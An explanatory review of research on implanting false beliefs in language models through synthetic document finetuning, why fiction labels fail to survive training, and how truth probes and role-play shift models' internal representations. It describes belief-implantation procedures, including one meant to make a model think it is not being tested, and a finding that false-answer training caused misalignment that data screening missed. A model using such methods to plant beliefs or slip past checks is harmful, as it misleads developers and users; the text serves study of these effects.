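A user can delete a false memory because it is stored as text outside the model, but a claim learned through finetuning is stored in the weights and can't be deleted this way. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on thousands of articles, each labelled as fiction, in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Ideally, the model would learn that these stories exist but still name Noah Lyles as the real winner. The developer can test this with two questions.

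| What the model learned | "Who won the men's 100 metres in 2024?" | "Do you know of any claims that Ed Sheeran won it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Noah Lyles | No |
| The claim without the label | Ed Sheeran | Yes, and he did win |
| The claim with the label | Noah Lyles | Yes, in some fictional articles |

The first question on its own can't distinguish a model that learned the label from one that learned nothing.

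### How researchers implant a false claim

Most of the evidence comes from synthetic document finetuning, which researchers use to give models false beliefs on purpose. They might want a model to think that nobody is testing it, for example, to see how it then behaves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
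2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might support the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then plan and write specific examples.
3. Have a model criticise and revise each document so that it fits the description and supports the claim clearly.
4. Put a short tag in front of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Finetune the target model to predict the documents and web pages, but not the tag.

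The training data includes the tag and the web pages because models trained without them tend to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For each claim, the main experiments trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in all. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Variety also mattered, since a model trained on paraphrases of the description could repeat the claim when asked but used it less in indirect reasoning.

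### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. One of their 24 false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

| Test | Example | After document finetuning | After a prompt asserting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in distant inferences | Estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens | Usually used the claim | Usually used the claim |
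| Resistance to challenge | Four turns of debate with a model that argues against the claim | Usually kept the claim | Often gave it up |
| Internal similarity to known facts | A probe trained on other true and false statements | Usually classified the claim as true | Usually classified the claim as true |

Another resistance test was to tell the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This lowered the finetuned models' belief in the false claim only slightly. Giving another model, Qwen3 32B, more time to reason had little effect, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

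Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more brittle. One of these "egregious" claims was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The finetuned model used this law to solve physics problems but could also identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A tester who gave the model only physics problems would have concluded that it believed the law. Less blatant claims, such as one that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air, held up better.

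A stricter probe also separated most of the implanted claims from real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe to find the false ones. It missed only the most plausible, which were all of the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. But the probe may have detected something other than disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

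*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that after synthetic document finetuning, a model may be playing a role or may believe the claim only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues partly address this by comparing finetuned models with an ordinary model told to pretend that a claim was true. The ordinary model kept up the pretence on simple questions but did much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the finetuned models mostly kept to the claim. This makes it unlikely that the finetuned models were simply pretending, though training might produce a more persistent role than a prompt does.

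Testers should also ask about unrelated facts. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an informal study of two small Llama models, used a probe to score true and false statements. In the larger model, true statements initially averaged 0.90 and false ones 0.02. Finetuning on one of three false claims shrank this gap from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Finetuning on ordinary dialogue left the original gap almost unchanged, but finetuning on maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause.

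### Disclaimers and pretending

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version described the document as synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the models easily recognised that it was false, so they could read the disclaimers.

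A different instruction worked when the researchers finetuned a model on conversations that began with a system prompt. The prompt stated the false claims, labeled them false, and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt for testing, the model did not treat the claims as true. A similar instruction at the top of documents helped less. Disclaimers in conversations without the instruction to pretend helped only with egregious claims.

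Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes training affect the model's ability to play roles but not its ordinary answers. Another possible explanation is that the model can copy the claims from the system prompt, so training does little to store them in the weights. However, the longer disclaimer also summarised the false claims and didn't protect against the plausible ones, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

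### Labelled and unlabelled documents compared

Mayne and colleagues (2026) coined the term "negation neglect" for models coming to believe claims in their finetuning documents even though the documents label those claims false or fictional. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested Qwen3 8B for this effect, using two of Mayne and colleagues' document sets and two new ones.

The first set is about Sheeran's Olympic victory and the second is about an invented dentist in Portland, with about 10,000 documents in each. The other two cover 24 invented novelists and a mixture of 50 other invented subjects, with a separate short finetuning run on a few paragraphs for each novelist or subject. In the labelled versions, each document has strongly worded passages before and after it saying that its contents are entirely imaginary. The table shows how often the finetuned models treated the claims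 as false. The averages and the bottom row are calculated from the published figures.

| Training documents | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 22% (±7) | 30% (±20) | 1% (±1) | 7% (±2) | 15% |
| Labelled | 22% (±3) | 0% (±0) | 1% (±1) | 12% (±2) | 9% |
| Effect of the label, in points | 0 | −30 | 0 | +5 | −6 |

The comparison between the rows matters more than the 9%. If the labels had worked, the figures in the second row would be much higher than those in the first, but they aren't. The lower average doesn't show that labels backfire, because the whole drop comes from the dentist case, where the unlabelled figure is very uncertain. On the mixed set, the labels may have helped slightly.

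The 22% for Sheeran may come mostly from one of Penman's five questions rather than from general doubt about the claim, since a model that always got one right and always failed the other four would score 20%. The table also has no row for the model before finetuning. That model could presumably answer that Sheeran isn't a sprinter, but it has no information about the invented novelists, so its best answer about them would be "I don't know". A tester should count that answer separately from "That person is fictional", since only the second answer shows that the model learned the label.

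The problem may extend beyond facts to behaviour. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found that a model finetuned on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden showed the behaviour almost as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

### The same label in a prompt

Models have much less trouble with a label when it is in the prompt. To produce model answers for another part of the work, Penman gave the same Qwen3 8B a passage about an invented material called Crysolene-7, with a notice that it was fictional. In Penman's example, the answer repeats details from the passage but calls the material, its discoverer and the research institute fictional. Penman also included the relevant real facts in the prompt and instructed the model to mention the fictional status, so the task was easier than noticing a label unaided.

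A model can connect a claim in its prompt to its source even when the claim isn't labeled as fiction. When the untrained model in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* went along with a false statement from its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. A finetuned model can't do the same with a training document, because the document isn't in its prompt.

Penman doesn't report how often the labels work when they are in a prompt. To measure this, a tester could show the model a single labelled document before finetuning and ask the same questions used after finetuning, with no further instructions. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the label's effect is lost in training.

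### Why finetuning might lose the label

Penman suggests, only as a guess, that the label is too small a part of the text. Finetuning adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the text, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a 500-token article has labels totalling 60 tokens, 500 of the 560 terms come from the article. The loss therefore mostly pushes the weights toward predicting sentences about Sheeran's training and his gold medal.

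The other explanation, which Penman takes from Mayne and colleagues, is that training favours solutions in which the claim is true. A model could predict the labelled articles equally well by learning "Sheeran won" or by learning "articles marked as fiction report that Sheeran won". Nothing in the articles penalises the first solution, because none of them shows what to write about Sheeran without a label. The second solution exists but is unstable, and further finetuning eventually moves the model away from it. Penman's results fit this account, since the models trained on labelled documents began close to the original model's neutral answers and drifted towards belief as they trained on more of them.

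Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimers are some evidence against the first explanation, because they took up more of the text and still didn't weaken belief in plausible claims. A direct test would make the labels as long as the articles. If the model still believed the claim, the share of label tokens probably wouldn't be the cause.

Under both explanations, the weights could still store a claim together with its fictional status. Penman's remedy edits the weight updates during finetuning, and the model trained this way treated the claims as false in about nine out of ten answers.

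### Learning which sources to trust

Models can learn to treat some training text as more reliable than the rest. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed this in experiments that replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. A definition might link the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, and a separate training example might ask what xyz did and give the answer "Queen".

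Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as source tags. In the first stage of finetuning, definitions with one tag, the reliable one, always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other never did. In the second stage, the model read new definitions with both tags but no questions about them. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag, even though all the new definitions were correct.

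The effect was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag, which is hard to explain.

In the first stage, the questions gave the model a reason to distrust one tag, because believing its definitions led to wrong predictions. Training with Penman's labels gave no such reason, because believing the articles about Sheeran never led to wrong predictions. Even with a reason to distrust the tag, the model absorbed some of the false information, although it made the training answers harder to predict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the unreliable definitions slightly lowered accuracy in that stage compared with having no definitions.

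Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in ordinary-looking documents. They replaced the people and institutions in them with well-known real ones or believable invented ones, or removed them. None of these changes affected how much the model believed the documents' claims. Perhaps an authoritative-sounding name has too little effect unless the model has learned, as it did with the tags, that the name predicts which claims are right.

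A small informal experiment suggested that familiar kinds of framing, such as attributing a document to a known fiction author or having a credible expert reject its claim, weaken a model's belief more than a statement that the document is false. But the experiment covered only one claim, and the experimenter later said the result was largely due to differences in wording and to the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim. The result is a reason to test author attribution properly, with many claims, but it isn't evidence that author attribution works.

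### Asserting a claim without believing it

A model can also learn to assert a claim that it still represents internally as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) reported in November that this can affect the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They finetuned Qwen3.6 27B on questions and answers about 12 topics, such as the Brexit referendum, using three versions of each dataset.

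| Dataset | Instructions to the model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|
| True | Answer from what really happened |
| Instructed-false | Answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never admit that this is false |
| Immersive-false | Answer from a detailed description of a world where Remain won, which you know to be true |

The researchers removed these instructions before finetuning, so the target model saw only questions and answers. Models trained on either false version asserted the false claim. To see what they still believed, the researchers scored true and false statements with a probe:

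surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of implanted false statements) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated text

A positive result means the probe still rates the truth above the implanted claim. Most models trained on immersive-false answers had negative results, so they had largely adopted the claim. Those trained on instructed-false answers kept more of their belief in the truth.

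Instructed-false training also produced more misalignment on 11 of the 12 topics, meaning that the models gave more harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. Among these models, those that retained more belief in the truth tended to be more misaligned (r = 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another). Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the conflict between what a model asserts and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

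That is plausible, but a correlation across 12 topics can't establish it. The model that wrote the instructed-false answers had been told to answer wrongly, which may have affected its wording. A simple word-count classifier told the two false datasets apart with 89% accuracy, although it did little better than chance on a topic it hadn't been trained on. One test would be to have the same people or model write a single set of false answers and vary only how strongly the target model disbelieves them.

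Data screening didn't catch the difference. A safety classifier flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any of the false datasets it checked. A developer who updates a model's facts therefore needs to test what the model believes afterwards and how it behaves on other subjects, as well as whether it gives the new answer. (The study didn't test synthetic documents, so the effect may be different there.)

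The instructed-false models did not learn a fictional frame because nothing in their training data marked the answers as fiction. Slocum and colleagues kept the instruction to pretend in their training conversations, and their model gave true answers again when the instruction was absent. Here the instruction was removed before finetuning, so the models learned to give false answers to ordinary questions. Comparing the two procedures on the same claims and the same model would show whether keeping the instruction in the training data also prevents the misalignment.

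### What this implies for novels

Developers train language models on a great deal of fiction, yet the models usually identify Hogwarts as a fictional school. If labels have so little effect in finetuning, something other than labels must enable models to distinguish novels from factual text.

One likely reason, as with Bikini Bottom, is that other texts describe Hogwarts as fictional. To predict reviews and encyclopedia articles about the books, a model has to learn that the school is fictional, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had to learn which tag was unreliable. In Penman's labelled documents, only the labels mark Sheeran's victory as fictional.

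Novels also have a recognisably fictional style, whereas synthetic documents usually imitate news reports, textbooks and online discussions, which are mostly factual in a model's original training data. A label calling such a document fictional conflicts with its style, so Penman's figures may exaggerate how readily a model would believe a short story labelled as fiction.

A model that knows a character is invented can still learn false claims from the book. For example, a reviewer will mention that the detective is fictional, but probably not that he was wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous. Like human readers, models may absorb such general claims more readily than details of the story's setting. Obscure novels are a further risk because they may have no reviews.

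Later finetuning can also damage a model's existing distinction between real and fictional things. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* measures this distinction as "reality separation", the average probability the model assigns to 24 real things being real minus the average for 24 fictional ones. Synthetic document finetuning on a single claim reduced reality separation, while training with the claim supplied in the prompt mostly preserved it. After finetuning a model on any fiction, testers should therefore check whether it still classifies fictional things, such as Hogwarts, as fictional.

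To test what makes a model keep a novel's claims separate from factual ones, a tester could write a new novel that includes some false general claims, then finetune copies of the model on four sets of texts.

| Training texts | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The novel alone | Whether its style is enough to mark it as fiction |
| The novel with a fiction label on every chapter | Whether a label adds anything |
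| The novel and separate reviews that treat it as fiction | Whether discussion in other texts works better than a label |
| The reviews alone | How much the model learns without reading the novel |

Adding ordinary web pages would make the sets equally long. The tester would then ask the model whether the main character is a real person, whether the planted claims are true, and what happens in the plot. The plot question checks whether the model learned anything from the novel. *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition* studies how models memorise text, but its web-like documents about invented events, and its questions about them, could supply extra material.

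If the model learned from the reviews and not the labels, it would probably call the main character fictional but still repeat the mistake about mushrooms, unless a reviewer had pointed it out.

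## Looking for the frame in the model's internal activity

A model can give the right answers without marking a premise as supposed, so a tester also needs evidence from inside the model. The probes from the finetuning studies can provide some, because testers can also use them to track a claim through a single conversation.

### How a probe finds a truth direction

At each layer of a language model, the activity for each token is a long list of numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded these lists while models from the LLaMA 2 family read simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They averaged the lists for true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted:

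truth direction = average activity on true statements − average activity on false statements

To score a new statement, a researcher multiplies each number in its list by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A statement with activity (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with activity (1, 3) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the probe rates the first as more likely to be true. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which adjusts the direction until it separates the training examples as well as possible.

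A direction found this way might reflect how probable the wording is rather than whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA 2 70B rates "France" as the most probable country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. They also changed the models' activity along the direction, which made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so the models use at least some of the information the direction captures.

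The negated statements also addressed an objection from Levinstein and Herrmann, who had shown that earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) reported in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that the probes failed even when their training data included negated sentences.

Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection matters more for fiction. A probe may have found one of the many properties that tend to go with truth, such as being widely believed, instead of truth itself. Some methods search for truth without labelled examples by looking for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. This test only requires coherence, and common beliefs or the world of a novel can be as coherent as the truth. A direction for what is true in *Harry Potter* could therefore pass it.

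### Three things a probe might track

Suppose a tester uses a probe to score "Paris is in Italy" before a story that places Paris in Italy, during the story, and after a signal that the story has ended. The expected scores depend on what the probe tracks.

| What the probe tracks | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | Low | Low | Low |
| Truth within the current context | Low | High | Low |
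| What the model's current role would say | Low | High, if the role accepts the premise | Low, once the model answers as itself |

A probe that tracks context is easy to confuse with one that tracks the role the model is playing. To separate them, a story that places Paris in Italy could include a character who wrongly insists that it is in France. While the model speaks as that character, a probe that tracks context should still rate "Paris is in Italy" as true, and a probe that tracks the role should not. An instruction to give wrong answers also helps, because it changes what the model should say without changing what is true in the world or in the story.

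Low scores throughout wouldn't show that the model had ignored the story. It could record the supposition in some other part of its activity.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The model read each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The researchers recorded its activity at the answer and used logistic regression to find a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. They summarised the separation on a set of test questions with a margin:

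margin = sum over all questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

Suppose the right and wrong answers score 3 and −2 on one question, and 1 and −1 on another. The margin is 5 + 2 = 7. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2 on the first question and 0 and 1 on the second, the margin becomes −3 − 1 = −4. A negative margin means the probe now scores the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones overall.

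In the first test, a user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, and in one the model said the Earth was about a million times larger than the sun. The margin on ordinary science questions shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way, and another model, Qwen3 14B, gave similar results.

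Since opposite day doesn't change any facts, this probe had probably learned to track the answer the model was supposed to give, which was always the true answer in the probe's training data. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, labelled by the real facts in both cases. They used this more robust probe for the remaining tests.

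### Conversations that reverse the reading

The researchers then gave Gemma two conversations as if it had taken part in them. One was a previously published discussion of whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually called itself a god.

By the end of each conversation, the margin on questions about its topic was negative, while the margin on general questions had changed little. Gemma's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

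| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

Gemma's score of 0% means that it consistently gave the answers that fitted the conversation, since random answers would have been right on about half of the yes/no questions. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because Lampinen and colleagues counted it as factual for the model to deny having subjective experiences, and people disagree about whether that denial is correct.

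The margin changed in much the same way when the researchers discussed consciousness with Gemma directly instead of using someone else's conversation. It also reversed in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma, but less strongly, and it hardly changed in the 4-billion-weight version. The smallest model may be worse at following a long conversation.

In another test, two language models followed a script in which they argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin moved back and forth depending on who was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction follows the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge hasn't changed. That explains the quick reversals well, but each speaker also asserts a view, so a probe that tracked the latest assertion would flip too. The researchers could test this by having each speaker finish with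 a fair summary of the opponent's case.

The margin changed much less after science fiction than after the conversations. It hardly moved after Gemma was given a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt less when the pretence is explicit.

This is encouraging evidence about leakage, but it covers only two stories. The conversations also differed from the stories in that the model made the false claims in its own voice. The questions came after the story had ended, when the real-world answers were appropriate. Asking "In the story, does anyone live inside the sun?" would show whether the direction can follow the premise while the fictional frame still applies.

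### Was the model still playing a role?

None of the main conversations ended with an exit signal, so some of the wrong answers about chakras may be continued role-play rather than leakage.

The closest thing to an exit signal was an extra exchange after the chakra conversation. The user told the model it had been under evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its responses. A scripted reply then criticised what the model had said. The margin on chakra questions moved much of the way back, but not above zero. Surprisingly, the margin on general questions fell, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly.

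That exchange gave the model a new role as a critic and also identified the wrong claims. A plain exit signal would be a cleaner test. More conversations would help too, since each one needs its own questions. The reported percentages are consistent with sets of as few as 22 questions about consciousness and 9 about chakras.

The changes also affect attempts to control a model by altering its internal activity. The researchers found that pushing Gemma's activity in a particular direction made it more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made "yes" less likely on chakra questions, although it worked as intended after the conversation about consciousness.

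### When the probe is the problem

A reversed reading can come from the way researchers trained the probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either.

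Gemma 2 9B, after training with rewards for playing the game, lied to the rival every time. The probe trained on allies then ranked almost all the rival cases the wrong way round. It scored 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activity, so the true value was still there to find. (The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a copy of the value stated in the prompt.)

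Lampinen and colleagues avoided the simplest version of this mistake by including opposite day in the training data. But their probe may have found another property, one that matches the truth on ordinary questions and on opposite day and differs from it in role-play. To check, they could train a probe on several role-plays, labelled by the real facts, and test it on a role-play it hadn't seen. If it picked out the factual answers about chakras, the model would have kept that information even though the first probe failed to detect it.

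There is some reason to expect this search to work. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, including scientific facts, logic and fiction. Most probes transferred well from one kind to another, but they failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or when a prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all of these cases did well on all of them, so when a narrowly trained probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the model no longer represents the truth.

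The test of transfer to fiction checked whether a probe could separate statements that are true within a story, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", from statements that are false within it. It didn't compare the probe's scores for fictional statements with its scores for real facts, which would show whether the probe scores both as true, with the fiction marked elsewhere in the model's activity, or scores all fictional statements lower.

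It isn't clear how far one direction can represent truth in general. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that separate correct from incorrect answers. In two small models, the directions for science questions, school subjects and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles to each other, which suggests separate directions for separate tasks. But the science direction still worked on related school subjects. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two probes poorly predicts whether one will work in place of the other. Adjusting for how much the model's activity varies along each direction gave far better predictions.

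### Role-play that hardly moves the probe

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a result nearly opposite to that of the chakra conversation. It tested 15 historical characters and types, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the statements in the main comparison were false claims that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through a substance called the ether. The others were false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

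Under each method of creating a role, statements the character would have believed scored somewhat higher than the others, but not as high as the true statements. Finetuning on answers written in character raised the scores of the character's beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. More intensive character training raised them by about 0.12.

Finetuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, caused a larger change. It raised the scores of false statements denying or excusing historical atrocities by 0.28. Training can therefore move the scores of false claims much further towards those of true ones than these role-plays did, even when it doesn't teach the model to play a character.

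The historical role-play study tested isolated statements, while Lampinen and colleagues tested answers to questions. This probably doesn't fully explain why their findings differ, because scoring the statements as if the model had made them gave similar results. The content of the prompt may matter more. A prompt that tells a model to be Darwin contains no argument for the ether, but the chakra conversation included a long discussion of chakras before the questions began. The studies also used different models and probes, so the best test would be to run both probes on the same conversations.

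An instruction can affect much more than a truth direction. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that a single harmless request to adopt a viewpoint rearranges many of a model's representations in line with that viewpoint's ideology. A tester who sees a truth score change should therefore check whether scores for unrelated properties also changed.

### Premises and the truth direction

Schouten and colleagues tested more directly whether truth directions respond to context. They gave models a premise followed by a conclusion that the premise supported or contradicted. For example, if a picture shows four children playing in water, it follows that the children are wet. They then compared the probability that a probe gave the conclusion with and without the premise:

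premise effect = probability with the premise − probability without it

On school science questions, one probe for Llama 2 7B gave conclusions an average probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. The researchers had trained this probe without any premises, so it hadn't been trained to detect them.

Irrelevant text also changed the probabilities. The researchers replaced each premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, then divided the size of the resulting change in probability by the size of the premise effect. The ratio, which would be zero if irrelevant text had no effect, was 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters. Training a probe on examples that included premises lowered the ratios to 0.58 and 0.52.

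These ratios count changes in either direction, so they don't show that the probe treated random characters like a real premise. Irrelevant text may have raised some probabilities and lowered others, while real premises mostly moved them the right way. With the real premises, the probe classified 93% of the conclusions correctly. But a change in the score for a single claim after a supposition doesn't show that the model has accepted the supposition, so probe scores need the same unrelated-sentence control as answers.

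In Llama 2 13B, the researchers also altered the activity at the premise so that it looked less true. Conclusions that the premise supported then became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and conclusions that it contradicted became more probable. This suggests that the model uses the direction when reasoning from a premise, which is one thing that representing a frame would require. (P-StaT doesn't test this, because its probe experiment changed only the labels.)

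In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far a passage turns a truth direction in four newer models with 3 to 12 billion weights. Passages that contradicted the models' stored knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with that knowledge. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random or mismatched text, so the effect of contradiction is not just due to adding more words.

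Those passages stated their claims as fact. To test for a frame, a researcher could introduce the same claims with "Suppose that" and see whether the direction turns less, or turns back after the text signals that the supposition is over.

### How models track what characters believe

When a character in a story is wrong about something, a reader has to keep the character's belief apart from the facts of the story. Language models can do this too, and researchers have traced part of the process. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied short stories in which two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. If someone asks what Carla believes is in her container, Llama 3 70B appears to find the answer in four steps:

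1. While reading, it labels each character, container and drink as first or second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and her container.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it uses their labels to look back and find the label "second drink".
4. It uses that label to look back again and find the word "coffee".

To test this, the researchers copied the model's activity while processing a second story into its processing of the first. The second story reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks, and the right answer to its question was the first drink, tea. Copying the activity from the end of the question made the model answer "beer" when it came from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when it came from layers after 56.

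"Beer" was the first drink in the original story, but it was not the right answer to either question. The middle layers must therefore have carried something like "the first drink" rather than a particular word. When a story says that one character can see the other, another lookback retrieves what the observed character did and adds it to the observer's beliefs.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also found that models use order of mention to locate facts. The difference in internal activity between a question about one person and a question about another stayed much the same when the names changed, but reversed when the people were mentioned in the opposite order.

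Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared belief with reality more directly in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In their main test, a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the real colour. They studied models from three families, all with about 7 billion weights.

One small part of the model's activity encoded a colour. Replacing it changed answers about Anna's belief and about reality almost equally, so it didn't encode whether the colour was believed or real. Another part, at the question, selected which of the two colours to report. Replacing that part with activity from another text made the model switch to the other colour in its own prompt, not to a colour from that text. Steele and colleagues say a companion paper finds the same arrangement for counterfactual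 and fictional contexts.

If so, researchers may be looking for the frame in the wrong place. These models select between belief and reality when they process the question, and the stored colour has no mark that could be switched from "supposed" to "asserted", as the earlier suggestion required. A model could therefore store both the premise and the fact correctly and still show leakage, because it selected the wrong one after the exit signal.

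The process may not be specific to beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied Qwen2.5 14B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some middle-layer heads respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Mostly the same heads respond to a photograph that has gone out of date, and to a copy of a list in computer code after the original has changed. Activity taken from the photograph task shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than activity taken from the belief task.

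### Where the comparison with fiction stops

A general way of keeping two versions of a fact and choosing between them would help a model handle fiction and suppositions. The experiments also show that these internal states affect the model's answers, which a probe alone can't establish. They make it more plausible that a model can represent a frame, but don't cover several things that a frame requires.

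In these stories, the prompt contains both possible answers. The model has to choose between blue, the colour Anna thinks the cup is, and red, its real colour. After "Suppose Paris were in Italy", the prompt contains only "Italy", and "France" has to come from stored knowledge. A mechanism that chooses between two passages of text might not be able to retrieve it. The stories also require little reasoning about consequences. Reporting that Anna thinks the cup is blue is easier than working out where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy.

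Attributing a false belief to someone else also differs from speaking as if it were true. A narrator can report what Anna believes without calling the cup blue. In a long role-play, the model itself produces the false claims, as it did in the conversation about chakras.

Representations of characters' beliefs can also be fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of two models with about 7 billion weights. Probes could detect both what a character believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe. The representation of the reader's belief was fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should have made no difference.

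Steele and colleagues' method could fill part of this gap. A researcher could give the model the supposition that Paris is in Italy, then record its activity on two questions, where Paris is under the supposition and where it really is. Replacing the part of the activity that selects the frame in the first question with the matching part from the second should change the first answer from "Italy" to "France", even though "France" appears nowhere in the prompt. If the same replacement also changed the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Italy to France, the selection would govern the consequences of the premise as well as the premise itself.

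## Telling inability from failure to use an ability

Suppose a user asks a model to imagine that Paris is in Italy, and the model still puts the Eiffel Tower in France. The model may be unable to reason from a false premise. Or it may have the ability but not have used it, perhaps because the wording was unclear or the prompt left no room for reasoning. A better prompt could fix the second problem but not the first.

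Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", so the slip is a failure of performance. Someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers need this distinction when they compare people with machines. Psychologists already use it with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When babies watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they expected it to fall.

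A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

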